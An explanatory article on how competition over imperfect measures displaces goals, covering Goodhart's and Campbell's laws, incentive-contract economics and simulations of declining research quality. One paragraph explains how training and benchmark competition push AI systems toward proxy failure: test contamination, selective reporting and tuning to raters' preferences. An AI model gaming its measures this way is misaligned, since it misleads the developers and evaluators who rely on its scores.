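# Proxy-based competition and cultural evolution: how measures come to displace goals

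## Goals, proxies and competition: the basic ideas

In proxy-based competition, rewards or survival depend on relative performance on a proxy, which is an imperfect measure of the competition's purpose. Universities rank researchers by publications, school authorities rank schools by test scores, and investors rank firms by profit. Economists, sociologists, students of cultural evolution and, more recently, computer scientists have all described how such measures tend to fail once people compete on them. Practices that score well spread, including some that serve the original purpose badly. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) combined the economic and evolutionary accounts in one theory, built around the terms goal, proxy and practice.

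Suppose a university department has one permanent post and a hundred applicants, and offers the post to whoever has published most. The goal is what a competitive system should achieve, which for the department is true and relevant research. The proxy is the measure that decides who wins, in this case the number of publications. Each applicant also has habits of work, such as how many subjects they test, how often they repeat an experiment before writing it up, and which statistical analyses they run. A habit that others can learn or copy is a practice. The system is competitive because an applicant's success depends on how much the others have published. Someone with fifteen papers gets the post if the closest rival has twelve, but not if a rival has twenty.

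Real committees look at more than the number of publications, but they give it a lot of weight. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, quote the biologist Terry McGlynn, who had sat on a number of search committees and did not "remember anybody looking at anybody's papers". They also report that evolutionary biologists hired in 2005 by the CNRS, France's national research organisation, had an average of 12.5 publications when hired, compared with 22 for those hired in 2013. Stiffer competition is the obvious explanation, but papers with many authors also became more common in recent decades, and a researcher can accumulate more of those without doing more work.

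Braganza defines both "proxy" and "goal" more broadly than the example suggests. The proxy is whatever summary ranking decides the outcome. If the committee weighs publication counts together with journal prestige, reference letters and an interview, the proxy is the weighted result. Adding criteria can make it a better guide to the goal, but it remains imperfect. The goal is harder to define. Braganza treats it as a social agreement about what the system should achieve, and accepts that some people regard such agreements as mere public justification. There may not even be an agreement, since committee members may hold incompatible goals, as Manheim (2023) points out in *Building less-flawed metrics*, and then perhaps no metric will correlate with all of them. Braganza holds that one must posit some goal, however rough, because otherwise nobody could tell that a measure had drifted away from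 it. A partial definition is enough. For example, most scientists would agree that a result nobody can reproduce does not advance knowledge, whatever else they think science is for.

### Why proxies are hard to avoid

The department would still need a proxy if it stopped counting and tried to judge quality directly. Candidates differ in many respects, and the committee has to rank them to pick one, which means compressing everything it knows about each candidate onto a single scale. It also has to decide this year, without some of the information that matters most. Whether a candidate's findings hold up will become clear, if ever, only after other laboratories have tried to repeat them. Measurement also costs money, since carefully reading everything that a hundred applicants have written would take several professors months. For the same reason, journals send a manuscript to only a few reviewers,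 and examinations contain a limited number of questions. Even a committee that read everything would rank candidates by its members' impressions, which are also a proxy.

These constraints help explain why the measures in use are so often the convenient ones. The h-index is the largest number *h* such that a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. The physicist J. E. Hirsch, who proposed it, recommended it as "easily computable", and Manheim cites it as a metric shaped largely by the available data.

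Braganza lists goals and proxies for several fields, together with the damage that critics attribute to each proxy:

| Field | Goal | Proxy | Alleged damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | True and relevant research | Publication count, journal impact factor (a citation average) | Findings that other researchers cannot replicate |
| Medicine | Patients' health | Patient numbers, profit | Bad care, overtreatment |
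| Education | Knowledge and skills | Standardised test scores | Teaching to the test |
| Markets | Subjective and objective well-being | Income, profit, GDP | Financial crises, global warming |

The last column lists accusations, some of which are easier to support than others. Anyone can observe a teacher drilling pupils for a test, but the claim that global warming results from competition for profit needs a much longer argument. Economists often start from the opposite assumption, that market success reflects value to consumers. Braganza wants to treat that assumption as an empirical question.

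The paper advises looking closely at how each proxy comes about, because that gives a clue to where it will mislead. Quarterly earnings leave out whatever takes longer than a quarter to pay off, so firms that compete on them are likely to neglect slow investments. Journals prefer positive findings, so a publication count favours researchers who obtain them, true or false. Even so, the paper does not call for abolishing proxies.

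### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

A proxy tends to become a less accurate measure of its goal once consequences depend on it. This is a greater difficulty than a fixed imperfection, which a committee could learn to allow for. The tendency is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

One of Goodhart's early tasks there was to find out whether economists could predict how much money people and firms would want to hold, given their incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used this as one argument for lifting its direct controls on lending and relying on interest rates instead. The reform came in 1971. By 1973 the relationship had broken down for broad money, which included interest-bearing deposits and was the Bank's preferred main indicator, but it still held for the narrower total, M1. Critics blamed lax monetary policy,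 but Goodhart thought the reform itself explained much of the failure, because it had led banks to compete for deposits by offering more attractive rates. In a memoir, *Whither Now?*, he recalled that similar equations became unreliable in most developed countries at the time, and that they almost always failed worst for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. He turned the observation into what he called a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his claim that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control.

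The American social scientist Donald T. Campbell reached a similar conclusion from evaluating public programmes. Campbell's law, stated in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), holds that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more the indicator is subject to "corruption pressures" and the more it tends "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of Campbell's examples, outside contractors in Texarkana gave schoolchildren extra teaching and were paid according to the children's gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the final test.

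Most people now quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ..." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote that sentence in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. She was adapting a formula that Keith Hoskin had published a year earlier.

Scholars dispute who deserves the credit. Manheim and Garrabrant think Campbell's law arguably came first, and Campbell presented a version of his paper in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, the year before Goodhart's footnote. Jeffery Rodamar has traced formulations of Campbell's law back to 1969. Braganza goes back further, to the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who wrote in 1936 about the unanticipated consequences of purposive action. The two laws also differ in content, as Manheim notes. Campbell described participants exploiting a metric, while Goodhart described an inference about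 a system failing when the rules changed, which can happen even if no one tries to exploit anything.

### Two routes to drift

The hiring department's use of publication counts can change research by influencing researchers' choices. Researchers see that publishing more papers helps them get hired, so they divide a large study into several short reports, drop a slow line of inquiry, or try one analysis after another until they get a publishable result. Economists have studied this route most closely, and the management scholar Steven Kerr summed it up in the title of a 1975 article, "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B".

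Counting publications can also change research through copying, even if nobody responds to the incentive. Two equally honest laboratory heads might work differently. One tests twenty subjects per study, because that is how she learned to work, and the other tests two hundred. The first laboratory finishes several studies while the second finishes one. Small studies miss many real effects, so a larger share of their positive results are flukes, but journals publish flukes as readily as discoveries. Doctoral students from the small-sample laboratory therefore leave with longer publication lists. The department hires them, and they teach their own students to test twenty subjects. After enough rounds of hiring, most of the department works with small samples, although no one chose to sacrifice rigour for success. Smaldino and McElreath compare the process to the evolution of the giraffe's neck,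 which grew longer over the generations without any giraffe having to stretch, because long-necked animals got more food and left more offspring.

This is cultural evolution: change in a population's practices through variation, copying and unequal success. Darwin's argument for natural selection rests on three conditions, and Smaldino and McElreath, who went on to build the argument into a simulation of competing laboratories, point out that research methods can meet all of them without any genes:

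- **Variation.** Research habits differ from one laboratory to the next.
- **Consequences for success.** Some habits yield more papers than others, and the department's hiring rule converts papers into posts.
- **Inheritance.** Students take over methods from their supervisors, and researchers elsewhere imitate laboratories that enjoy prestige. The copies are inexact, which keeps up the supply of variation.

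Braganza equates the proxy with what evolutionary theorists call fitness, since it summarises which practices will reproduce. Someone could interrupt the process by weakening any of the three conditions. If a department drew lots among all competent applicants, using small samples would give them no advantage. If students learned statistics from an independent institute, they would be less likely to pick up their supervisor's bad habits.

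The right remedy depends on which route is operating. A researcher who knowingly cuts corners may respond to persuasion or stricter rules. Persuasion is less likely to work on people who believe they are already working properly. Smaldino and McElreath observe that poor methods have persisted despite decades of corrective guidelines from statisticians, and they conclude that institutions have to change what they reward. The routes are hard to tell apart from outside, and the rise in publications among CNRS recruits fits both. They can also combine, since a trick may begin as deliberate gaming and then spread among people who take it for normal procedure. Choice can also work against selection, because some researchers care about the goal for its own sake. Braganza models how far such people can hold back the evolutionary pressure, and when competition leaves them in what he calls lock-in,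 where they value a goal but cannot serve it well.

### A worse measure and a worse outcome

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, make a single claim that covers both routes. They argue that whenever a system rewards or selects its members by an imperfect proxy, it also creates a pressure that pushes the proxy and the goal further apart. They call the resulting divergence proxy failure, though it need not be a complete breakdown. They expect it only where nothing in the system counterbalances the pressure.

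The term covers two kinds of damage. Sometimes the proxy becomes less informative. If some applicants divide each of their studies into three papers and others do not, the publication count becomes a poorer guide to who does good work, but the research itself does not change. In other cases, pursuing the proxy harms the goal. Applicants who publish more by testing fewer subjects per study add false findings to the literature, and other scientists can waste years building on them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, make a similar distinction between a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising the metric is useless for the goal, and a strong one, under which it is harmful.

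John and colleagues describe a campaign against rats in colonial Hanoi that produced both kinds of damage. In 1902 the French authorities, who feared the plague, offered residents one cent for every rat's tail. Residents handed in thousands of tails, but people soon noticed live rats without tails running through the city, which showed that a tail no longer meant a dead rat. Some residents then began to breed rats for the bounty. When the authorities ended the scheme, the breeders released their worthless rats, and the rat population surged.

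AI systems raise the same questions because training makes a measure the target from the start. Developers repeatedly adjust a model to improve a number that stands in for something they want, such as correct or helpful answers. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) concludes that Goodhart's law applies to deep learning by definition. Competition enters when developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a benchmark score loses its connection with the underlying ability once developers train on data that contain the test items, report their results selectively, or tune a model to its raters' preferences. Developers may do some of this knowingly, but John and colleagues use research on machine learning to show that proxy failure can follow from optimisation alone,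 without anyone intending to game the measure. In this respect, training is more like the spread of small samples through the department than the applicant who pads a publication list.

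## Economic theory: paying people by an imperfect measure

An applicant who pads a publication list is responding to an incentive, and economists have a theory of the harm such responses can do. In this theory, a principal, such as an employer, cannot observe the effort of an agent, such as a worker, and so pays for results. The classic models assumed that the results captured everything the principal cared about, so the main drawback of such pay was that it exposed workers to bad luck. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, admits to "continuing embarrassment" that the classic model could not represent the problem in the title of Steven Kerr's 1975 article, which is rewarding A while hoping for B.

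Kerr had collected cases involving politicians, soldiers, doctors and orphanage directors, among others. The updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), starts from the premise that most organisms find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or pretend to, often neglecting everything else. Kerr blamed the people who design rewards for being fascinated by simple numerical standards and for overemphasising the parts of a job that are easy to see.

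Gibbons adds later cases from business. The food company Heinz paid its division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year, and the managers produced steady growth by shifting the dates of shipments and paying early for services, at some cost to the firm. Sears paid its car-repair mechanics according to the profits on repairs that customers authorised, and the mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs. A bonus without an all-or-nothing threshold might have removed much of the problem at Heinz. At Sears the measure itself was the problem, so a different formula for converting repairs into pay would not have fixed it.

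### Workers with several tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, formalized Kerr's point. They begin with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to give up encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills the tests covered. Both can be right, because pay for results affects how a teacher divides her attention as well as how hard she works.

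A school deciding whether to reward test scores therefore has to consider how well it can measure the rest of a teacher's job, as well as how accurate the tests are. In the model, the case for rewarding one activity weakens as the activities that compete with it for time and attention become harder to measure. The case is stronger if the activities help each other, for instance if mastering the basics makes it easier for pupils to learn to reason.

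### Baker's cosine rule

The economist George Baker found a way to put a number on the loss. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes any performance measure by two quantities: distortion, which is how far it steers effort in the wrong direction, and risk, which is how much it exposes workers to chance. The simplest version, which Gibbons sets out, leaves risk aside. Let the vector a = (a₁, a₂, …) list how much effort the agent puts into each task. Then:

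- The value to the principal is f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …, where f lists what a unit of effort on each task is worth.
- The measure is g·a, where g lists how much a unit of effort on each task raises the score.
- The agent receives a fixed salary plus b for each unit of the measure.
- Effort costs the agent |a|²/2, so each further unit on a task is more tiring than the last.

The agent chooses a to maximise b(g·a) − |a|²/2. Another unit of effort on the first task raises pay by bg₁ and the burden of effort by a₁, so the agent stops where a₁ = bg₁. The same holds for every other task, so a = bg. The direction of effort therefore depends only on the measure g. A higher pay rate b makes the agent work harder without changing that direction.

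The principal and the agent share a surplus, which is the value produced minus the cost of effort. Pay drops out of the sum because it only moves money from one to the other. Substituting a = bg gives

surplus = b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2.

The surplus is largest when b = f·g/|g|², which equals |f|cosθ/|g|, where θ is the angle between f and g. The surplus is then |f|²cos²θ/2. If the principal could pay for value directly, the agent would choose a = f and the surplus would be |f|²/2. The best contract based on the measure therefore achieves a share cos²θ of that surplus. Baker had proposed the cosine as an index of how well a measure fits its purpose, and Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, squares it so that the index equals this share.

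Suppose a teacher has two equally valuable tasks, teaching basic skills and teaching reasoning, and the test covers only basic skills. Then f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0), and the angle between them is 45°. The best pay rate is 1, and at that rate the teacher puts one unit of effort into basic skills and none into reasoning. The surplus is 1 − ½ = ½. Ideally she would put one unit into each, for a surplus of 2 − 1 = 1, so the school gets half the possible surplus.

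The table applies the formula to four angles, with pay rates given as fractions of |f|/|g|, the right rate for a perfect measure. The last column shows the result if the principal still pays that full rate when the measure is imperfect.

| Angle θ | Best pay rate | Share of ideal surplus at the best rate | Share at the full rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 45° | 0.71 | 50% | 41% |
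| 60° | 0.5 | 25% | 0% |
| 90° | 0 | 0% | −100% |

At 60°, a principal who pays the full rate does no better by employing someone than by leaving the work undone, because the effort costs as much as its output is worth. At 90°, the agent works hard and produces nothing of value. Incentives should therefore be weaker when the measure is worse.

Braganza's model uses some of these symbols differently. Here g is a vector that describes the measure. In Braganza's model, g is a single number for how strongly someone cares about the goal, θ is the direction of a person's practice, and γ is the angle between proxy and goal.

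A measure can be highly correlated with value even when the angle between them is large. In an example Gibbons takes from Baker's work, a division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price rise and fall together because the business cycle moves both. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, so a manager working for an earnings bonus will neglect the long run.

The exact percentages also depend on the assumption that effort on one task does not make another easier or harder. Budde considers a case where only the first of two tasks has value but the measure counts both equally. The angle is 45°, so the simple rule gives 50%. If effort on either task makes the other less tiring, an ideal worker would do some of both anyway, and the share rises to 75%. If the tasks compete for the worker's energy, the share falls below 50%. Budde concludes that a measure matters only through the actions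 it leads people to take, and that comparing it with the goal without considering those actions can mislead.

### Why fixed wages are common

Economists had long wondered why so many people receive a fixed wage when theory implied that they should be paid for results. Part of the answer is in the table, where the best pay rate falls to zero as the measure's angle approaches 90°. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be best even when part of the job is easy to measure.

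Their example is a homeowner who hires a contractor to remodel a house. The homeowner could offer a bonus for finishing on time, but cannot measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and the job is worth nothing if the contractor provides none of these. The contractor is content to do some work for its own sake and does not mind how he divides his time. Once the homeowner offers a bonus for speed, every hour spent on detail costs the contractor money, so he spends none. If he receives a fixed fee, he works for as long as he is content to and divides the time as the homeowner asks. The fixed fee is therefore best, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

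This argument depends on people being willing to do useful work without a bonus. In the cosine model, an agent with b = 0 does nothing, so a fixed wage is only the least bad response to a useless measure. The contractor, however, is willing to do good work without a bonus, and a fixed wage protects that willingness from being diverted by one. Teachers who care about reasoning, or scientists who care about the truth, may be in the same position.

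Some patterns in business fit the theory. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept what remained, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive based on sales or profits. In the theory, this is because franchisees benefit from the long-term value of their restaurants and so have a reason to look after them, which a salaried manager with a large sales bonus would lack. Electronic components firms were also more likely to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents, when they found individual sales hard to measure.

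Such comparisons cannot rule out other explanations. Holmstrom and Milgrom themselves mention that homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would make a deadline clause hard to enforce. Paying by the piece also works well in some jobs. Gibbons cites a firm that installed car windshields and switched from salaries to piece rates. Output rose, partly because workers tried harder and partly because the new scheme attracted people who did well under it. Gibbons regards the case as an exception because few jobs are as narrow and easy to monitor.

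Employers who want strong incentives can instead redesign the job, judge the work differently, or choose different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, so that a bonus in the first job draws no attention away from the second. The manufacturer Lincoln Electric combined piece rates with a bonus, about half of a worker's pay, that depended on the supervisor's opinion of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. *Misaligned agents* (2026), an economics paper, finds that the best contracts for company managers reward well-measured results more heavily, which leads managers to put too many resources into those results. Larger bonuses for the poorly measured results would only encourage more gaming, but the firm can reduce the distortion by selecting the right manager.

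### When nobody sets the pay rate

All these remedies require someone who can apply them. To choose b, the principal has to know how each task contributes to the goal (f) and to the score (g), and must be free to change the rate. An owner who knows the trade well may come close. If the owner gets the rate wrong, economists often assume that competition will correct the mistake, since firms with badly designed pay should lose out to their rivals. Braganza points out that economists often rely on this assumption to explain fixed wages, inferring that such contracts must serve firms well because they survive.

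The assumption does not always hold even in business. Sears abolished its commission plan in 1992 under pressure from regulators more than from rival garages, after California state officials had prepared to close its repair business there.

In science, no single principal sets the rate. Hiring committees, journals and funding agencies each reward publications for their own reasons, and together they determine the incentive a researcher faces. If a department gave publication counts less weight, its researchers would still need grants from agencies that count them. If pursuing the measure harmed research (an angle above 90°), the formula would give a negative pay rate, and a well-informed principal would reward people for publishing less. No one in the system has the authority to do that. Science as a whole also has no obvious rival that would replace it if it rewarded the wrong things.

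An economy has a further problem because the proxy is profit, which also determines which firms survive. If profit diverges from people's well-being, competition for profit cannot be relied on to realign them. Braganza doubts that societies face any competition with one another that would reliably correct the divergence. He therefore expects misaligned incentives to be a more serious problem for societies than for firms. His argument shows that a safeguard may be missing, but theory alone cannot settle how much damage results.

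### Contests and sabotage

A pay rate per unit also does not reflect how academic posts are awarded, which is by rank, however small the margin. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) analyses such competitions. Two workers each produce an output that depends on their investment in skill and on luck. The one with the higher output receives a large prize W₁ and the other a smaller prize W₂. Each worker invests until the cost of one more unit of skill equals (W₁ − W₂)h, where h is how much that unit raises the chance of winning. Only the gap between the prizes affects how much workers invest, while the size of the prizes affects whether they enter. When luck matters more, extra skill raises the chance of winning by less, so the employer needs a wider gap to produce the same investment.

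When workers do not mind risk, a contest with well-chosen prizes is as efficient as the best piece rate. It can also be cheaper to run, because it is often easier to tell which of two people did better than to measure how much each produced. Lazear and Rosen use this to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day she becomes president, even though her skills do not. The prospect of the higher salary motivates every vice-president for years beforehand.

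In their model, output is exactly what the employer wants. If contestants have several tasks and the one with the higher score g·a wins, the same reasoning gives a = bg, with (W₁ − W₂)h in place of the pay rate b. A contest on an imperfect measure therefore distorts effort just as a piece rate does, and the cosine rule still applies. An employer who understood this would narrow the gap between the prizes as the measure got worse. In academic hiring, the gap may be the difference between a permanent post and leaving research, and nobody set it according to how accurate publication counts are.

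Unlike piece rates, contests also give people a reason to sabotage one another. A contestant can win by doing better or by making a rival do worse, and with two contestants, lowering the rival's output by one unit helps as much as raising one's own by one unit. A scientist might withhold data from a competitor or write an unfairly harsh review. This can happen even if the contest measures output perfectly, because rewards depend on comparison. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argued that firms can reduce sabotage by narrowing pay differences among workers they compare with one another. Large prizes encourage both effort and sabotage, so some narrowing is efficient even though it may disappoint the best workers.

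*Sabotage in contests*, a survey of the theory and evidence, including laboratory tests, reports that most sabotage is aimed at the ablest contestant.

According to *Sabotage in contests* (2015), the mere possibility of sabotage also reduces productive effort. Contestants have less reason to excel if they expect standing out to make them a target. Sabotage should be more tempting when there are fewer rivals. If a hundred people apply for one post, an applicant who harms one rival helps the other ninety-eight as much as themselves, but when only two candidates remain on the shortlist, the saboteur alone benefits.

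## Simulations of selection: how careful research methods lose out

In the economic models, people see what the measure rewards and adjust their work to it. In 2016 Smaldino and McElreath built a simulation to test whether research methods could deteriorate through copying alone. The simulated laboratories never cheat or consider which methods are rewarded, and they keep their original methods until they close.

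Smaldino and McElreath suspected that this was happening in real science, partly because the statistical power of published behavioural studies had not improved in six decades. But that record cannot show why methods stayed poor. They used a simulation to test whether their explanation was logically sound. If poor methods did not spread even under the explanation's own assumptions, the explanation would be wrong.

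### How the model works

The model contains 100 labs, and each has three traits:

- Power, *W*, is the chance that the lab gets a positive result when its hypothesis is true.
- Effort, *e*, is the care the lab takes over its data and analysis, on a scale from 1 to 100.
- The replication rate, *r*, is the share of its studies that repeat a published finding instead of testing a new idea.

Power here covers everything a lab does between choosing a hypothesis and announcing a result, so it is broader than the statistical power of a test. A lab could achieve perfect power by declaring every hypothesis true, but it would then also confirm every false one. Avoiding that takes effort. Smaldino and McElreath express the trade-off in a formula for the false-positive rate α, which is the chance of a positive result when the hypothesis is false:

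α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

Careful work also takes longer. At each step of the simulation, a lab starts a new study with probability

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

so a lab with the minimum effort of 1 starts a study at every step, and a lab with the maximum of 100 does so at 60% of steps.

Each step begins with a science stage. Labs that start a study usually test a new hypothesis, which has a 10% chance of being true. Smaldino and McElreath thought this was generous for many fields. Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones, and each such paper earns the lab one point.

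In the evolution stage that follows, one lab closes and another opens. The program picks ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten at random, and the one with the most points becomes the parent of a new lab. The new lab inherits its parent's traits with occasional small mutations. Effort, for example, has a 1% chance of changing, typically by about one unit. Since one lab in a hundred closes at every step, a lab lasts about 100 steps on average. Smaldino and McElreath ran the simulation for a million steps and averaged the results of 50 runs.

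### Why effort falls

At the start, every lab has a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.8/(1 + 0.2 × 75) = 0.05, the conventional level. Of every 100 new hypotheses, 10 are true and 90 are false. On average, a lab gets positive results for 8 of the true ones and 4.5 of the false ones. So 12.5% of its studies produce a paper, and 36% of those papers are wrong. The lab starts a study at 62.5% of steps, so it publishes about 0.08 papers per step (0.625 × 0.125).

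The same calculation for lower levels of effort gives:

| Effort *e* | Chance of starting a study | False-positive rate α | Papers per step | Share of positive results that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.625 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 36% |
| 15 | 0.765 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 69% |
| 5 | 0.860 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 82% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 88% |

A lab with minimum effort publishes almost nine times as much as a lab with an effort of 75. It starts 1.6 times as many studies, and each study is 5.4 times as likely to give a positive result. Most of its advantage therefore comes from false positives rather than speed.

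Effort falls in small steps. A mutation might lower a lab's effort from 75 to 74, which raises its output by about 0.6%, or a twentieth of a paper over its lifetime. Luck matters far more than that in any single comparison between labs, but lower effort brings a small advantage at every point on the scale, and the simulation repeats the comparison a million times. When Smaldino and McElreath held power at 0.8 and let effort mutate, average effort fell to its minimum and false findings came to dominate the literature.

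They also tried the reverse, holding effort constant and letting power mutate. Power and the false-positive rate both rose to 100%, so labs confirmed every hypothesis they tested. The researchers consider this outcome unrealistic because institutions can measure at least some aspects of power and insist on a minimum. False positives are much harder for reviewers to detect, so the runs with falling effort are more relevant.

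The low-effort lab in the table also publishes more true findings than the careful one (0.08 per step compared with 0.05), because power in this model does not depend on effort. The damage comes from its 0.6 false findings per step, which readers cannot tell apart from the true ones.

How far the result applies to real science depends on the model's assumptions. Smaldino and McElreath expect effort to decline as long as negative results are harder to publish or careful work takes longer, and at least one of these holds in most fields. But they did not vary all the parameters systematically. They also made publications the only route to success, while real careers depend partly on the importance of the work and the respect of colleagues. They accept that such factors may be enough to maintain good methods in some disciplines. Their model also leaves out scientists' concern for the truth for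 its own sake, which Braganza's model adds.

### Replication and penalties

Scientists can check one another's findings, so a lab that risks exposure might do better by being careful. Smaldino and McElreath tested this under conditions that strongly favoured replication. Journals published every replication, whatever its result, and each one earned the lab that did it half a point. The original lab gained a tenth of a point if its finding was confirmed and lost 100 points if the replication failed, which was more than a lab making the minimum effort would earn from new findings in an average lifetime.

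In *Five Models of Science, Illustrating How Selection Shapes Methods*, Smaldino (2022) recalls that he and McElreath expected such an extreme penalty to stop effort from declining. Effort fell more slowly when a quarter or half of all studies were replications, but it still reached the minimum.

To see why, they compared two kinds of lab in a simpler simulation without evolution, half with an effort of 75 and half with an effort of 15. Without replication, the low-effort labs clearly did better. With enough replication, the high-effort labs scored higher on average because they received fewer penalties. But some low-effort labs escaped detection by chance, and those labs had the highest scores of all. In the full model, the highest-scoring of ten labs becomes the parent, so a practice can spread even if it ruins most of the labs that use it, as long as it also produces the few with the highest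 scores.

Selection of top performers can favour other gambles too. *The Cultural Evolution of Science* (Wu, O’Connor and Smaldino, 2022) describes a model by O’Connor in which some labs do dependable work and others take risks that seldom succeed but bring large rewards when they do. Risky science can spread because the luckiest risk-takers outscore everyone else. But if what they achieved is too hard to repeat, their successors do badly and cautious science wins.

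Two further features of the replication runs probably weaken the penalty. First, the replicating labs also become careless. Initially, a false finding fails 95% of replications and a true one fails 20%, since a lab with a power of 0.8 misses one true effect in five. Once effort has reached the minimum, a false finding fails only 33% of the time, so the penalty hardly distinguishes good work from bad. Second, labs choose findings to replicate at random from as many as a million published results, but each lab lasts only about 100 steps. Later in a run, most replications therefore test the work of labs that have already closed, which the penalty can no longer affect.

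Neither feature justifies fining scientists whose work fails to replicate. Someone had seriously proposed such fines, but Smaldino calls them a terrible idea because even good studies sometimes fail to replicate.

### The coding error

Smaldino and McElreath also ran a version in which the replication rate could evolve. They reported that the rate rose slowly from 1% to about 8% while effort collapsed. This was the only important result that an independent check did not confirm.

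Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model in a different programming language. They worked from the published description without looking at the original code, and the original authors joined only later. The runs in which power or effort evolved gave final values within 1% of the originals. The runs with fixed replication rates and the comparison of high-effort and low-effort labs showed the same patterns as before.

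When the replication rate could evolve, however, it climbed to nearly 100% after about 730,000 steps and then fell again. Because of a mistake in the original program, each lab decided whether to replicate a finding using the initial rate of 1% instead of its own rate. A lab's own rate could mutate, but it had no effect on what the lab did or how well it scored. The apparent rise to 8% was random drift in a number that started close to zero and could not go below it.

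The scoring rules explain the temporary boom. At an effort of 75, a study of a new hypothesis earns 0.125 points on average, because journals reject the negative results. A replication always earns half a point, four times as much, so labs that replicate more take over. But a replication earns the same half point however carelessly it is done, and a lab with minimum effort completes 1.6 times as many replications as one with an effort of 75. As Kohrt and colleagues point out, effort falls *because* replication is rewarded. Ignoring penalties, new research earns more than replication once more than half of new hypotheses give positive results, which happens when effort drops below about 4. Labs then return to new research with their careless methods, and the false-positive rate rises to 0.67, as in the original.

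In a correction to the paper, Smaldino and McElreath (2023) acknowledged the error and maintained that it did not affect their conclusions. They are right about the final level of effort, although the corrected runs need more than a million steps to reach it. The corrected result is also more instructive than the original, because a count of replications is itself a proxy, and labs that compete on it neglect quality just as they do when they compete on new findings.

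### When careful labs choose better hypotheses

In the original model, a careful lab is no more likely than a careless one to test a true hypothesis. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, changed this assumption and obtained a very different result. In their version, effort also goes into developing theory and studying earlier work, which helps a lab to choose ideas that are more likely to be true. The chance that a hypothesis is true becomes

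P(T) = (b₀ + b₁(e − 1)) / e

It equals b₀ (1% in their main simulations) at minimum effort and approaches b₁ (25%) as effort increases. Effort still slows a lab down, but it now also helps the lab publish, because true hypotheses are more likely to give positive results.

Stewart and Plotkin also replaced the formula for false positives. In their version, a lab that uses the most powerful methods with minimum effort confirms every hypothesis it tests, but its false-positive rate falls steeply with a little more effort and then levels off at a technical minimum that depends on the field. If that minimum is 4%, the lab's false-positive rate is 100% at an effort of 1, 8% at an effort of 2, and 5% at an effort of 7.

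The next table shows how many papers such a lab would publish per step, assuming that it never misses a true effect and that effort slows it down as much as in the original model. In the middle column, labs have to work to find good hypotheses. In the last column, a quarter of all hypotheses are true whatever the lab does.

| Effort *e* | Effort raises the share of true hypotheses from 1% towards 25% | 25% of hypotheses are true at any effort |
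|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.186 | 0.290 |
| 3 | 0.199 | 0.267 |
| 7 | 0.210 | 0.237 |
| 20 | 0.200 | 0.208 |

In the last column, lower effort always means more papers, so selection drives effort down to the minimum. In the middle column, a lab with an effort of 7 publishes less if its effort rises or falls slightly. If it becomes less careful, it chooses worse hypotheses, and more of them fail because it still tests them fairly strictly. Effort therefore settles near 7, where only about 14% of positive results are false.

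This accounts for Stewart and Plotkin's most surprising finding. In their simulations, effort collapsed both when all labs had only weak hypotheses and when all labs had strong ones without having to work for them. It rose only when labs had to work to tell strong hypotheses from weak ones. Good theory may therefore sustain effort only if it is difficult to apply, since otherwise careful labs gain no advantage from it.

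Their result does not guarantee good science, because minimum effort remains a second stable state. As the top row of the table shows, a lab with minimum effort publishes almost five times as much as the careful lab. Careful labs survive in the simulations because effort changes by only one unit at a time, and the first steps down reduce a lab's output. If a lab could switch to minimum effort at once, it would publish more than all the careful ones, and others would copy it. Gradual change is a reasonable assumption about habits that students absorb over years of training, but it is less convincing for a shortcut that a researcher can pick up in an afternoon.

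The recovery also depends on the new formula for false positives. In a supplement, Stewart and Plotkin show that effort still collapses if they keep the original formula and let power evolve, even when labs can choose their hypotheses. They consider this a flaw in the original formula, under which no amount of effort can prevent false positives once power reaches its maximum. But holding power at 0.8, as Smaldino and McElreath did, does not solve the problem, because with the original formula and the new rule for choosing hypotheses, output still rises from 0.15 to 0.67 papers per step as effort falls from 75 to 1.

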